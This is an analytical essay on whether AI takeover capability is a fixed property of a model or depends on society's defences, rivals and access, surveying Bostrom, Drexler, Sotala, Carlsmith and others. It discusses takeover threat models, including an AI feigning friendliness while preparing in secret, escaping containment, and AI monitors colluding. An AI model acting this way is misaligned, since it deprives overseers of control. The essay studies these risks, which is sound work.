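# Absolute and relative conceptions of AI takeover capability

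## What "capable of takeover" can mean

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will, and people cannot reverse it. Whether any AI system could do this is one of the central disputes in AI safety, and part of the dispute arises because "could" is ambiguous. Some people who say that a system could take over mean that it has passed a level of intelligence at which it can do so no matter what the society around it does. Others mean that the system is strong enough relative to the obstacles it faces, so the same system might succeed against one society and fail against another.

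The two claims require different evidence. If takeover capability depends only on the model, a developer can determine it by testing the model before release. If it also depends on the model's surroundings, the developer needs to know how secure the world's software is, which other AI systems are running, and what accounts and machines the model can reach. The answer can then change from year to year without any change to the model.

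### The basic terms

Takeover is the most extreme form of AI power-seeking. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it alongside milder forms such as interfering with shutdown, deceiving humans, or helping another AI gain power. The essay allows for "an AI or set of AIs", so a takeover need not put a single AI in charge. It also need not involve human extinction, since people might live in reasonable comfort under an arrangement they never chose and cannot undo.

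An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Misalignment affects whether a system would attempt a takeover, while capability affects whether the attempt would succeed. Capability has to be assessed separately, because an obedient system may be capable of takeover and a hostile one may be incapable of it.

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom* quotes his definition of a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms human minds in "virtually all domains of interest". A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in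 the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. A state does not have a decisive strategic advantage just because it could wreck civilization with nuclear weapons, since others could wreck that state in return.

Takeover and decisive strategic advantage are similar but not identical. A human government could have a decisive strategic advantage without any AI being in control, and AI systems could have irreversible control over the major decisions without achieving "complete" domination.

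### Two conceptions and a notation

On the absolute conception, takeover capability is a property that a model acquires at a roughly fixed level of ability. On the relative conception, it depends on the society an AI faces as well as on the AI's own abilities and resources.

A little notation makes the difference exact. It is a convenience devised for the purpose, and none of the works discussed below uses it.

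- c is the AI's ability: how well it plans, persuades, does research, and writes and breaks software.
- r is its resources and access when an attempt begins: computing power, money, accounts, permissions.
- s is the state of society: its defences, the other AI systems in it, and how far its essential functions depend on AI.
- p(c, r, s) is the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, given those three things.
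- c*(r, s) is the threshold: the least ability at which p reaches some chosen level, such as one in ten or one in two.

In one line:

c*(r, s) = the smallest c for which p(c, r, s) ≥ the chosen level

On the absolute conception, c* hardly varies as r and s vary, whereas on the relative conception it varies a great deal. Both sides must mean variation within a realistic range, because everybody agrees about the extremes. A model on a disconnected computer whose output nobody reads will not take over, and an AI system that already controls a society's weapons and power stations would have little more to do to take over.

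Suppose ability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the threshold for takeover, c*, is 70 in a careless society and 74 in a well-guarded one. A model measured at 80 is above the threshold in both, so there is no need to examine the society. If c* is instead 40 in the careless society and 95 in the well-guarded one, whether a model at 80 is capable of takeover depends on which society it is in. A model at 99 would still be above the threshold in both, and a holder of the relative conception can say so without contradiction. The two conceptions disagree only about models that fall between the lowest and highest plausible values of c*, and the underlying disagreement is about how wide that range is.

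Neither conception is inherently more alarming than the other. Under the absolute conception, the threshold could be so high that no one will reach it for decades, while under the relative conception, it could be not far above what systems can already do if society is badly prepared.

The notation makes two simplifications that matter later. First, it treats ability as one number. Bostrom expected AI systems to have very different profiles of skill, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 online reading group post that summarizes the sixth chapter of his book, and two systems with the same average ability could have quite different chances of taking over. Second, r covers only the resources a system starts with, and an able system may get more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes this possibility in its notion of a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has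 the capabilities to cause a loss of control and either has the necessary resources, affordances (openings for affecting the world) and permissions or could acquire them independently. If great ability reliably brings great resources, the starting value of r hardly matters, which is one way to arrive at the absolute conception.

An uncertain threshold is also easy to mistake for a relative one. TakeOverBench is a website that collects test results relevant to AI takeover. Its announcement, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, says that nobody knows exactly where the capability "red lines" lie and suggests "red regions, given uncertainty". Such a region reflects ignorance about where a line falls, so better threat models and measurements would narrow it. But if c* varies with r and s, better measurement of the model would not narrow the region.

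### The test: change the society, then change the access

A claim that a model could take over may be about the model alone or about the model and the society around it. One way to tell is to keep the model fixed and vary the society. Power companies might have repaired the weak points in their software, or a dozen rival developers might run equally strong systems. In the reverse cases, the software is still vulnerable or there are no rival systems. The claim is about the model alone if it stays true in all these cases. If it becomes false in any of them, it is about the model and its surroundings together, even if it mentions only the model.

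The second half of the test holds the society fixed and changes the AI's access. For example, the same model might run first on a sealed test server, and then as ten thousand copies in charge of a large company's accounts. The two halves of the test can give different results. The claim "An AI that commanded the armed forces could take over" depends heavily on access but may be true in many different societies. The claim "A superintelligence could talk its way out of any box and win from there" is meant to hold even when the society and the access change.

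Speakers often assume a particular society without mentioning it. The claim "This system could take over if someone released it tomorrow" is about today's society as well as the system, so it may no longer be true in five years. Adding a condition such as "if nobody else had comparable AI" affects the claim even more. A fairly modest system may qualify under that condition, because the monopoly supplies most of the advantage, but fall far short without it.

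Safety plans also rest on assumptions about c*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by patching critical infrastructure quickly before AI becomes good at attacking it. The stated aim is to keep the resources and capabilities needed to cause severe harm relatively high. This is a proposal to raise c* by changing s. The paper covers several kinds of harm, not only takeover, but the proposal makes sense as a measure against takeover only if c* can change.

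### Bostrom's definition and the argument people take from it

Bostrom's book contains both conceptions, in different places. Its sixth chapter lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be of special use to an AI seeking control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
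- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for building military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning what the rest would cost

For Bostrom, an agent has a "superpower" only if its capabilities in the area "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". He notes that at most one agent can therefore hold a particular superpower at a time. A superpower is relative by this definition, because an AI with the hacking superpower would lose it if a rival gained the same skill, even if nothing inside the AI changed.

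The argument most readers remember, by contrast, doesn't depend on how well society is defended. The publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* says that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. No amount of preparation by gorillas would have helped them. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a 2018 discussion by AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala of his own work, reduces the reasoning to two steps, neither of which involves society: an AGI (an artificial general intelligence, with roughly the breadth of a human mind) could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would enable it to take over the world.

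A superintelligence outperforms humans, but an agent with a superpower must outperform the rest of civilization combined, including every other AI. The argument that a superintelligence would have superpowers therefore needs a further premise, that no other AI is comparably strong. Bostrom's scenario supplies this premise. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself, until it is the main force behind its own progress and sets off an intelligence explosion. It prepares in secret while appearing friendly, then acts openly. No rival remains because the AI pulls ahead so quickly, and a slower process might leave several systems at a similar level.

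Another objection to the gorilla comparison is that a large gain in intelligence may not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised it in his review of the book, which the reading-group post quotes. He argued that brains grew a great deal in the lineage before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power, and suggested that the machine might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. A participant in the reading-group discussion added that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people now but had a tiny fraction of our capabilities, because those capabilities came from accumulated culture. Another replied that early humans had already spread over the planet in a way that chimpanzees never did.

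An AI can inherit human culture by learning from what people have written, so the argument from culture is a weaker objection to AI takeover capability than Davis's argument. Davis questions whether more intelligence keeps yielding more power, and that doubt applies whatever the state of society.

The same chapter also defines a threshold that is absolute, which Bostrom calls the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds it if a patient, prudent agent with those capabilities and no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. This threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence already suffices. It is absolute because the definition assumes no opposition. Spreading through the universe is a different goal from taking over a human society, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests that much of the difficulty of takeover comes from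 opposition.

### Supercapabilities, superpowers and crucial capabilities

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) separates two parts of Bostrom's idea. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards, whoever else has it, while a superpower, as in Bostrom, requires that others lack it. Drexler treats supercapabilities as a robust consequence of superintelligence. He argues that superpowers follow only when supercapabilities are combined with strong asymmetry, which he calls "path-dependent and potentially subject to choice".

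He grants in the same section that AI applied to AI research could open a wide gap between the leader and the runner-up, and that this gap could provide a decisive strategic advantage, so he is not claiming that the asymmetry is unlikely. The distinction means only that a system's astonishing abilities do not by themselves imply that it will dominate. How often the asymmetry arises is a separate question. He makes a further argument that a world that had prepared with equally strong AI could hold out.

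Sotala responded to the two-step argument by considering AI that falls short of superintelligence. Superintelligence matters to the argument because it is assumed to include the cognitive abilities needed for a takeover, but an AI might have those abilities and no others. Sotala calls them crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, while allowing that others exist. In the abstract of his book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he writes that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

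Sotala writes that how much of a crucial capability is dangerous is "a highly contextual question". In biological warfare, for example, the level of offensive skill that poses a major risk depends on the level of the world's defences, so c* rises and falls with s. His other example concerns access. Someone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, so a large enough r can replace nearly all of c. For superintelligence, however, he is willing to assume something close to omnipotence. He is therefore consistent in being an absolutist about the extreme case and a relativist about everything short of it.

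Sotala also set a lower threshold for danger. He defined a major strategic advantage as a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. He included this lower level because a failed takeover attempt could still kill millions. If two AI systems could each win by preparing long enough, each risks being overtaken by the other, so either might act early despite poor odds.

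A major strategic advantage is therefore different from takeover capability, and evidence for one does not support the other equally strongly. A society can suffer a terrible attack and still control its future. But Sotala notes that a catastrophe could disrupt institutions and planning and so make a later failure worse. An attack that fails to achieve takeover can therefore lower c* for the next attempt.

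The access half of the test sorts these terms a little differently from the society half:

| Term | Does changing society alter what qualifies? | Does changing the AI's access alter it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | Only if human intellect changes | No |
| Supercapability | No | No |
| Superpower | Yes | Depends on whether "capabilities" include equipment |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes | Yes |
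| Level of a crucial capability that is dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| Major strategic advantage | Yes | Yes |

Both changes leave the terms that describe minds and skills nearly the same, but not the terms that describe winning or doing great harm. Most arguments about takeover begin with a term near the top of the table and end with one near the bottom.

### Relative to what?

Calling takeover capability "relative" leaves open what the AI stands in relation to. At least four candidates turn up in the literature.

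Superintelligence is defined by comparison with human intellect, and a test result such as "better than expert virologists" is relative in the same sense. But human intellect changes slowly, so in practice the comparison sets a fixed threshold. Someone can therefore call capability relative in this sense and still hold the absolute conception of takeover.

The strength of rival AIs, by contrast, can change within months. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, held that a rogue agent's chance of gaining control depends mostly on its capabilities relative to those of other agents, "not on the absolute level", and therefore worried chiefly about capabilities concentrating in few hands. Drexler expects the combined capabilities of other systems to exceed those of any single system. Both views assume that the other systems would oppose a takeover attempt. If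 they join it, their capabilities add to the attacker's strength instead of society's. Rivalry may also give each system a reason to try sooner, as Sotala pointed out, even as it lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

Society's defences include secure software, vaccines, police, armies and working institutions. In the discussion of Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a case of decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men with better technology had twice defeated millions. Others answered that the invaders had seized the opposing leaders, that they had brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and that rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, and might advise one human faction in a war against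 another. His reply is fair, but it strengthens the relative reading, because it is far from clear that the same Spaniards would have won without the epidemics and the discontented subjects.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano thought that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world at the time, because the world was completely unprepared. He added that he would be surprised if that were still the case once human-level AI looked plausible. His first claim is about c* in 2014. His second is a forecast about s, and it could be wrong even if what AI can do doesn't change.

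Discussions of takeover most often leave out one relation, the AI's own need for people. In a comment on LessWrong, Otto Barten presented this need as a counterargument to existential risk, on the grounds that "intelligence needs society to become powerful" and that society will lend itself only to an intelligence aligned with it. He acknowledged that the argument has less force where some humans in a laboratory or a government cooperate with the AI. Sotala's scenarios also show that needing people weakens an AI's position only if those people can tell when to withhold their help. A company might release an AI for profit, or keep it officially confined as an adviser whose advice has never been wrong and which no employee dares to overrule.

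### General and specific abilities

Philosophers who study ability have long known this about "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with two tennis players who have the same training. One stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, and nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has only the general ability, because she knows how to serve but can't do it now.

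Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, applied this kind of analysis to AI. They analyze general abilities, which they call generic, such as the ability to hit a home run, as opposed to the ability to hit one on the next pitch. On their account, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They also separate competence from performance. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that competence in a badly lit room, though they may perform poorly there. Similarly, a clumsy prompt can hide what a language model can do.

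By this standard, someone can legitimately say that a model on a sealed server is capable of takeover. They are ascribing a general ability, which the server, like the missing racquet, only keeps the model from using. A security engineer can just as legitimately say that the model cannot take over from inside that server. The two claims contradict each other only if they use "can" in the same sense.

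Society is harder to place in the analogy than a server is, because it could count as part of the lighting or part of the vases. Suppose that forgers improve until Kevin can no longer tell their work from the real thing. Neither his mind nor the lighting has changed, but the task has become harder, and most people would say that he has lost the ability to detect current forgeries. An opponent who resists an AI is like the forger. A tester can treat the surroundings as mere conditions when the task is adding two numbers, because that task is the same everywhere. But in a takeover, society is what the AI has to overcome, so even someone describing its general ability needs to specify which societies they mean.

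A related distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Kadri Vihvelin, is between narrow and wide abilities. Narrow abilities depend only on an agent's internal constitution, so exact duplicates must share them. Wide abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings. Unlike humans, AI models are routinely copied exactly. If a developer runs one copy of a model in a test laboratory and another inside a bank's network, the copies will have the same narrow abilities but very different wide ones.

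What counts as "the model" is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat the surrounding software as background conditions. They add that a feature testers hold fixed in every evaluation may reasonably count as part of the model. If testers give the system a web browser in every evaluation, the browser effectively moves from r into c. Anyone who holds "the model" fixed in the test should therefore say which tools it includes.

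The encyclopedia takes the distinction closest to the dispute over takeover, between global and local abilities, from Simon Kittle. An agent can exercise a global ability in a wide range of circumstances and a local one only in a narrow range, and abilities can fall anywhere in between. For example, a tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a rather local ability. On the absolute conception, takeover ability is global almost as soon as a model has it, so a model that could take over one realistic society could take over nearly all of them. On the relative conception, takeover ability stays local across a wide range of capability levels, so a model can have it in one country or decade but not in another.

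## When a large enough advantage in intelligence settles the question

An AI might be so much more intelligent than people that it could take over any society it was likely to meet. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, made another in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they hold that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

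None of these writers sets out the argument in exactly the following form, but it combines their main points:

1. An AI far more able than people in every intellectual field would have many independent routes to control.
2. Defenders could block some of the routes, but others would stay open, including some that nobody had thought of.
3. AI ability would rise so fast that society had little time to change before such an AI arrived.
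4. The AI would therefore exceed the takeover threshold in any society that could plausibly exist at that time.

The conclusion applies only to superintelligence. Someone can accept it and still think, as Sotala does, that a weaker system's chances of taking over depend heavily on its surroundings.

### Many routes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in a 2025 essay on AI power-seeking. He thinks the classic literature focuses on a superintelligent agent that can take over extremely easily and in an extremely wide variety of ways, which is a somewhat stronger condition than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. High odds of success and many routes to it are separate properties in principle, but Carlsmith expects them to go together, because an AI likely to succeed despite many possible obstacles probably has alternatives when one plan fails.

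The same reasoning applies to restraints inside the AI. If developers train an AI never to lie or kill, it might find a way to take over that doesn't count as lying or killing by its own definitions. Carlsmith thinks this problem may not be so hard in practice if developers have good control over the AI's inhibitions. They could also rule out manipulation, hacking and anything else people would object to, which might block most routes to takeover.

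Additional routes help an attacker only if they don't all fail together. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of closing any given route. A single route then stays open 10% of the time. If there are twenty and the defences succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Raising the defenders' success rate to 99% per route reduces this to about 18%. But if all twenty routes need the same computing power, and defenders have a 90% chance of cutting it off, the chance that any route stays open is again 10%. A long list of imaginable attacks is therefore weak evidence by itself that an AI could take over. The number of attacks with no common point of failure matters more, and the AI must still find an open route and follow it to the end.

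Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim about routes in the chapter "We'd Lose". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions the chapter answers, such as how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, gives the book's first explicit premise as the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. That is an absolute claim, since its only condition concerns what the AI wants. But destroying humanity is not quite the same as taking over. An AI that killed everyone would not control the future if it then stopped running because nobody maintained the power stations. To conclude that the AI could take over, one also has to show that it could keep itself supplied without people.

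These authors think society's choices matter earlier, because people can still decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence. MIRI's main work is now to persuade humanity to stop before anyone does. This is consistent with the absolute conception, on which society can't win a contest with a superintelligence but can prevent one from starting.

### A fast rise

In Bostrom's argument, speed both keeps rival AIs behind the leader and gives the rest of society little time to adapt. The first claim is much less secure than the second.

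The case for a widening lead is clearest in a very simple model that Carlsmith mentions in order to question it. Each project's ability grows faster than exponentially, so any small lead eventually becomes arbitrarily large. For example, suppose ability grows in proportion to its own square. Then

ability = 1 / (k × time remaining)

where k is a constant and ability becomes infinite when the time runs out. Two projects follow this curve one month apart. When the leader has twelve months remaining, the follower has thirteen, and the leader is about 8% ahead. When the leader has one month remaining, it is twice as able as the follower. With three days remaining, it is about eleven times as able.

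No real process becomes infinite, so at best the model describes a limited period before something such as a shortage of chips slows the leader down. Carlsmith doesn't think the model holds once real-world factors are included. Under ordinary exponential growth, a fixed lead in time gives a fixed ratio of ability. If ability doubles every six months, a project with a one-month lead stays about 12% ahead.

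Exponential growth could still be too fast for society. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, reports a conservative estimate by the research group Forethought for the period after AI matches human researchers. Total research capability would grow about fivefold a year, or ten million times in a decade, which would be enough for more than three hundred years of technological development at current rates. If every project grew fivefold a year, a project with a one-month lead would be only about 14% more capable than its nearest rival, so no single project might win. But legislatures, armies and power companies would have ten years to cope with centuries' worth of new technology, including weapons.

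### What the argument has to establish

In the notation introduced earlier, the argument has to establish that

c > the highest value of c*(r, s) across all the plausible values of r and s when the AI arrives

To be capable of takeover, an AI must exceed the threshold for society as it is when the AI appears, which may be higher than today's. Suppose the threshold is now 60 and ten years of determined preparation could raise it to 95. An AI at 80 would be capable of takeover if it appeared tomorrow, but might not be if it appeared after those ten years. If it appeared within a year, society might have time to raise the threshold only to 65, and 80 would still be enough. A faster rise in AI ability therefore reduces the advantage over today's threshold that is required for the argument to hold. An AI at 99 would exceed the threshold even after the full ten years of preparation.

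The first superintelligence should be compared with the society that faces it, which may have AI that is nearly as strong. A review of the book in Lawfare instead asks who would win if a superintelligence were in conflict with "all 8.3 billion humans alive today", who have no superintelligence of their own. According to the blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), most discussion of AI until recently rested on a related assumption, that a single AI would end up in control. People sometimes assumed this because they expected explosive self-improvement and sometimes gave no reason.

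### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler describes a society for which the argument's conclusion would be false. He expects superintelligent-level abilities to arrive first as services, meaning systems that perform bounded tasks, and only later in agents with broad goals of their own. In the meantime, people could use the services to prepare without opposition. He proposes four steps:

1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defences. The simulations favour the attackers in the quality of their methods but can give the defenders an arbitrarily large advantage in resources.
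2. Society deploys the resulting defences, with resources to spare, before it faces a real attack.
3. Continuing surveillance establishes reliable upper limits on the physical capabilities of anyone who might be untrustworthy.
4. Security services use ample resources to stop threats, planning for the worst attacks found in the simulations.

The surveillance matters most for the absolute conception. If the defenders knew how much hardware, material and energy a superintelligence had, and kept that amount small, they would not have to outthink it in every exchange. The outcome would depend largely on resources rather than intelligence, and Drexler thinks the defenders' resources could be enormous. He also points out that some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security, so greater hacking skill would not defeat what those proofs guarantee. The proofs don't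 rule out other methods, however, such as bribing a technician.

One reply is that the defenders may not finish in time. Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch and sets aside how people with conflicting interests would carry it out. He also grants that a wide gap could open between competitors, in which case the leader might have a superintelligent agent before anyone else had the defences.

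The defenders must also be able to trust their own AIs. Systems that ran the surveillance and security services would have far more access than an ordinary attacker, so if they were misaligned, the defenders' preparations would have made takeover easier. Drexler proposes using many different systems with competing, bounded tasks, because he considers collusion among such systems fragile and easy to disrupt. His argument is about how to design systems that don't exist yet, so it is hard to judge how strong it is.

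His example refutes the claim that a superintelligence could take over every possible society, but not the claim that it could take over every plausible one, because a defender of the absolute conception can reply that nobody will have built the prepared world by the time superintelligence arrives. The disagreement then becomes a forecast about timing, which people can influence. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it. Some of that readiness might be better alignment, which wouldn't change who would win a conflict. But a delay that long would also make well-defended societies more plausible, which would weaken the argument from speed.

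### The world the first superintelligence would enter

Carlsmith's objection assumes much less preparation than Drexler's. He finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities escalated extremely fast. Even in a fairly fast takeoff, somewhat weaker AIs would have changed the world before the agent arrived, and some of them would have helped the same developer secure its computers and test its monitoring. Other developers' systems would be improving too. Carlsmith also doubts that anyone knows how much of an advantage superintelligence gives over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

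Part of the uncertainty is about what people mean by "superintelligence". Carlsmith distinguishes a minimal superintelligence, which only just counts as vastly superhuman across the board, from whatever would exist after an intelligence explosion reached its realistic limit. He asks whether a minimal one could take over today's world with near certainty and in very many ways, if its developers contained it reasonably competently and kept it from improving itself. His best guess is that it would easily get past present-day containment and that various paths to takeover would then be plausible.

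That guess is alarming, but it only concerns plausible paths in today's world, while the absolute conception requires near-certain success in every world that might exist by then. Carlsmith finds it especially unclear whether the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage over the rest of civilization, including other AIs, without improving itself further. A developer that wants to use such an AI for medicine or engineering therefore has a reason to block its opportunities for self-improvement, but would be relying on that restriction to hold.

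Carlsmith also identifies the weak point in his objection. His optimism about avoiding a single dominant AI depends on the work of other powerful AIs, which may also be misaligned. He thinks restricting a superintelligence's options would itself take a large amount of roughly superintelligent work. A developer might have to get that work from another dangerous agent, or from many slightly weaker ones that could join forces with the system they were supposed to restrain.

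People may be able to reduce their reliance on AIs that could go wrong. Checking software for hidden access, for example, doesn't require an AI with long-term goals. People can also use tools whose behaviour they can verify, and in some settings defence may be so much easier than attack that a weaker AI can hold back a stronger one. Carlsmith lists these possibilities but still expects this reliance to be hard to avoid.

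### Intelligence and power

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the right thing to compare is power, not intelligence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as a "normal technology", they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like the reading-group participant who pointed to accumulated culture, they attribute humanity's power to its knowledge and technology.

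According to Narayanan and Kapoor, growing capability would first give AI systems power, and that power would then lead to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say that people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping capable systems from gaining power, and so try to make powerful systems safe through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping capable systems from becoming powerful, using methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system only the access its task requires. In the notation used here, they expect a high c to be manageable if people keep r low.

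They also doubt that c will pull as far ahead as the argument assumes, because they compare AI with people who are using AI. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions bear on takeover because strategizing and social manipulation are among Bostrom's six superpowers. On persuasion, they give little weight to tests in which people lose almost nothing by complying, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus donated to charity.

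In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) objects that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin may be the most intelligent people alive. But they are not what people picture when they think of superintelligence.

One reply is that intelligence is a means to power. Yudkowsky and Soares title their first chapter "Humanity's Special Power" (*Resources for Chapter 1*), and people had to invent the technology that Narayanan and Kapoor credit. An able AI could likewise add to its initial resources, but that doesn't show that c determines r. A politician's power depends on the cooperation of many people and usually takes years to build, and anyone making this argument needs a reason to think an AI could get around both limits.

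*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a MIRI series that presents its individual authors' views, argues that an AI wouldn't have to seize power because people would hand it over. Companies give the best available system access to whatever makes money or saves effort. In 2016, for instance, Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%. A system able to threaten humanity would almost by definition be the most capable one around, so it would probably already be running much of the economy when it became dangerous.

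To show why caution would fail, the essay describes two investment firms with equally good AIs. One firm studies each recommended trade before making it, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money. Narayanan and Kapoor predict nearly the opposite, that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. Their evidence includes self-driving cars, where Waymo has a reputation for caution and the best safety record, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence.

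Both sides could be right about different periods. Oversight is worthwhile when an AI often makes visible, expensive mistakes, as early self-driving cars did. Once the mistakes become rare, checking every decision mostly adds delay. The investment example describes that later period, but it is invented and doesn't show that the period will arrive or that regulators would let firms stop checking.

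The essay is also pessimistic about switching off an AI that people depend on. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics warned that this would reduce productivity and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. A shutdown of advanced AI would last longer and do more harm. For example, a hospital using AI to save two hundred patients a week instead of one hundred would go back to saving one hundred. Many people might also not believe in the threat.

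Strictly speaking, this is a relative argument, because the AI gets its power from what society does. It supports the absolute conception only if nearly every plausible society would behave the same way. The essay predicts that they would "absent coordination structures that do not presently exist", so a society that built such structures would be an exception.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, raises a similar difficulty for their own side. Factories saw little benefit for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains depended on redesigning factories around production lines. Slow adoption would limit how much an AI could reach. But Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, and if they did, power companies and governments might be just as slow to adopt new defences. Their essay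 also excludes military AI, which is one of the most direct ways to turn capability into power.

### Global vulnerability without a single winner

Much of the worry remains even if no AI ever gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith describes this worry in terms of a global vulnerability condition, in which humanity stays in control only because people succeed in restricting what AIs can do, because AIs with a substantial chance of gaining power choose not to try, or both. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), likewise treats a sudden or concentrated takeoff as inessential to the basic argument for risk.

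His typology separates conditions that people often confuse. A vulnerability is local if the worst result is limited, such as an AI interfering with its own training, and global if failure could end human control altogether. In some cases, people still hope that security measures will block every dangerous option, while in others they know that an AI could escape if it wanted to and are relying on its motives.

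Carlsmith also separates easy power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from attempts with a lower but still significant chance. In the notation used here, the two differ in the level of p that defines the threshold. An AI that is almost certain to win needs only a mild preference for being in charge to try. If its chance is one in ten, it has to weigh the probable consequences of failure against what it would get by cooperating. People often say that an AI "can" take over without specifying which level of p they mean, though this affects whether the AI would try.

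The remaining distinctions concern how many AIs take part and whether they work together:

| Form of takeover | Example | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI | A single system escapes and overcomes all opposition | It can succeed without other AIs' help |
| Several AIs, coordinated | An AI monitor knowingly approves another AI's harmful actions | They are misaligned, able to coordinate, and prefer this arrangement to a deal with humans |
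| Several AIs, uncoordinated | One company's AI stops obeying, and the rival AI that people ask for help then does the same | They are misaligned and stop obeying too close together for people to correct one before the next |

When counting the AIs involved in a takeover, Carlsmith treats each running copy of a model as a separate AI, so ten thousand copies acting together are many coordinated AIs. He would still call it a one-AI takeover if a single copy escaped and then multiplied. Copies of the same model are likely to share any misalignment, and similar training methods may produce similar faults in different companies' models.

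Shared faults can remove most of the protection that extra AIs provide. Suppose three AI systems guard against a superintelligence, any one of them could stop it if aligned, and each has a 20% chance of being misaligned. The chance that all three are misaligned is 0.8% if their faults are independent, but 20% if they always share the same fault, in which case the second and third systems add no protection.

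Takeovers by several AIs need more explanation than takeovers by one, because more than one system has to go wrong. Part of the explanation could be a war or natural disaster that makes an attempt more attractive to many AIs at once. The first AI to rebel could also prompt others to join. Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to avoid a single AI with a decisive advantage. He considers global vulnerability much harder to avoid and expects it to be the default result of building superintelligent agents.

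### When the absolute conception is a good approximation

Someone judging a claim about superintelligence can treat takeover capability as a property of the model when the following conditions hold:

- The system is far beyond a minimal superintelligence, or nothing prevents it from improving itself until it is.
- It arrives faster than society can design and deploy defences against it.
- The defenders have no AI of comparable strength that they can trust.
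- It can gain the resources it needs without permissions that people are able and willing to withhold.

A large enough gap in ability might suffice even if one of the other conditions fails. For example, if the AI could defeat even Drexler's prepared world, how quickly it arrived would no longer matter. Nobody has shown that an AI could do this, so in practice the absolute conception depends heavily on speed and on the lack of trustworthy rivals.

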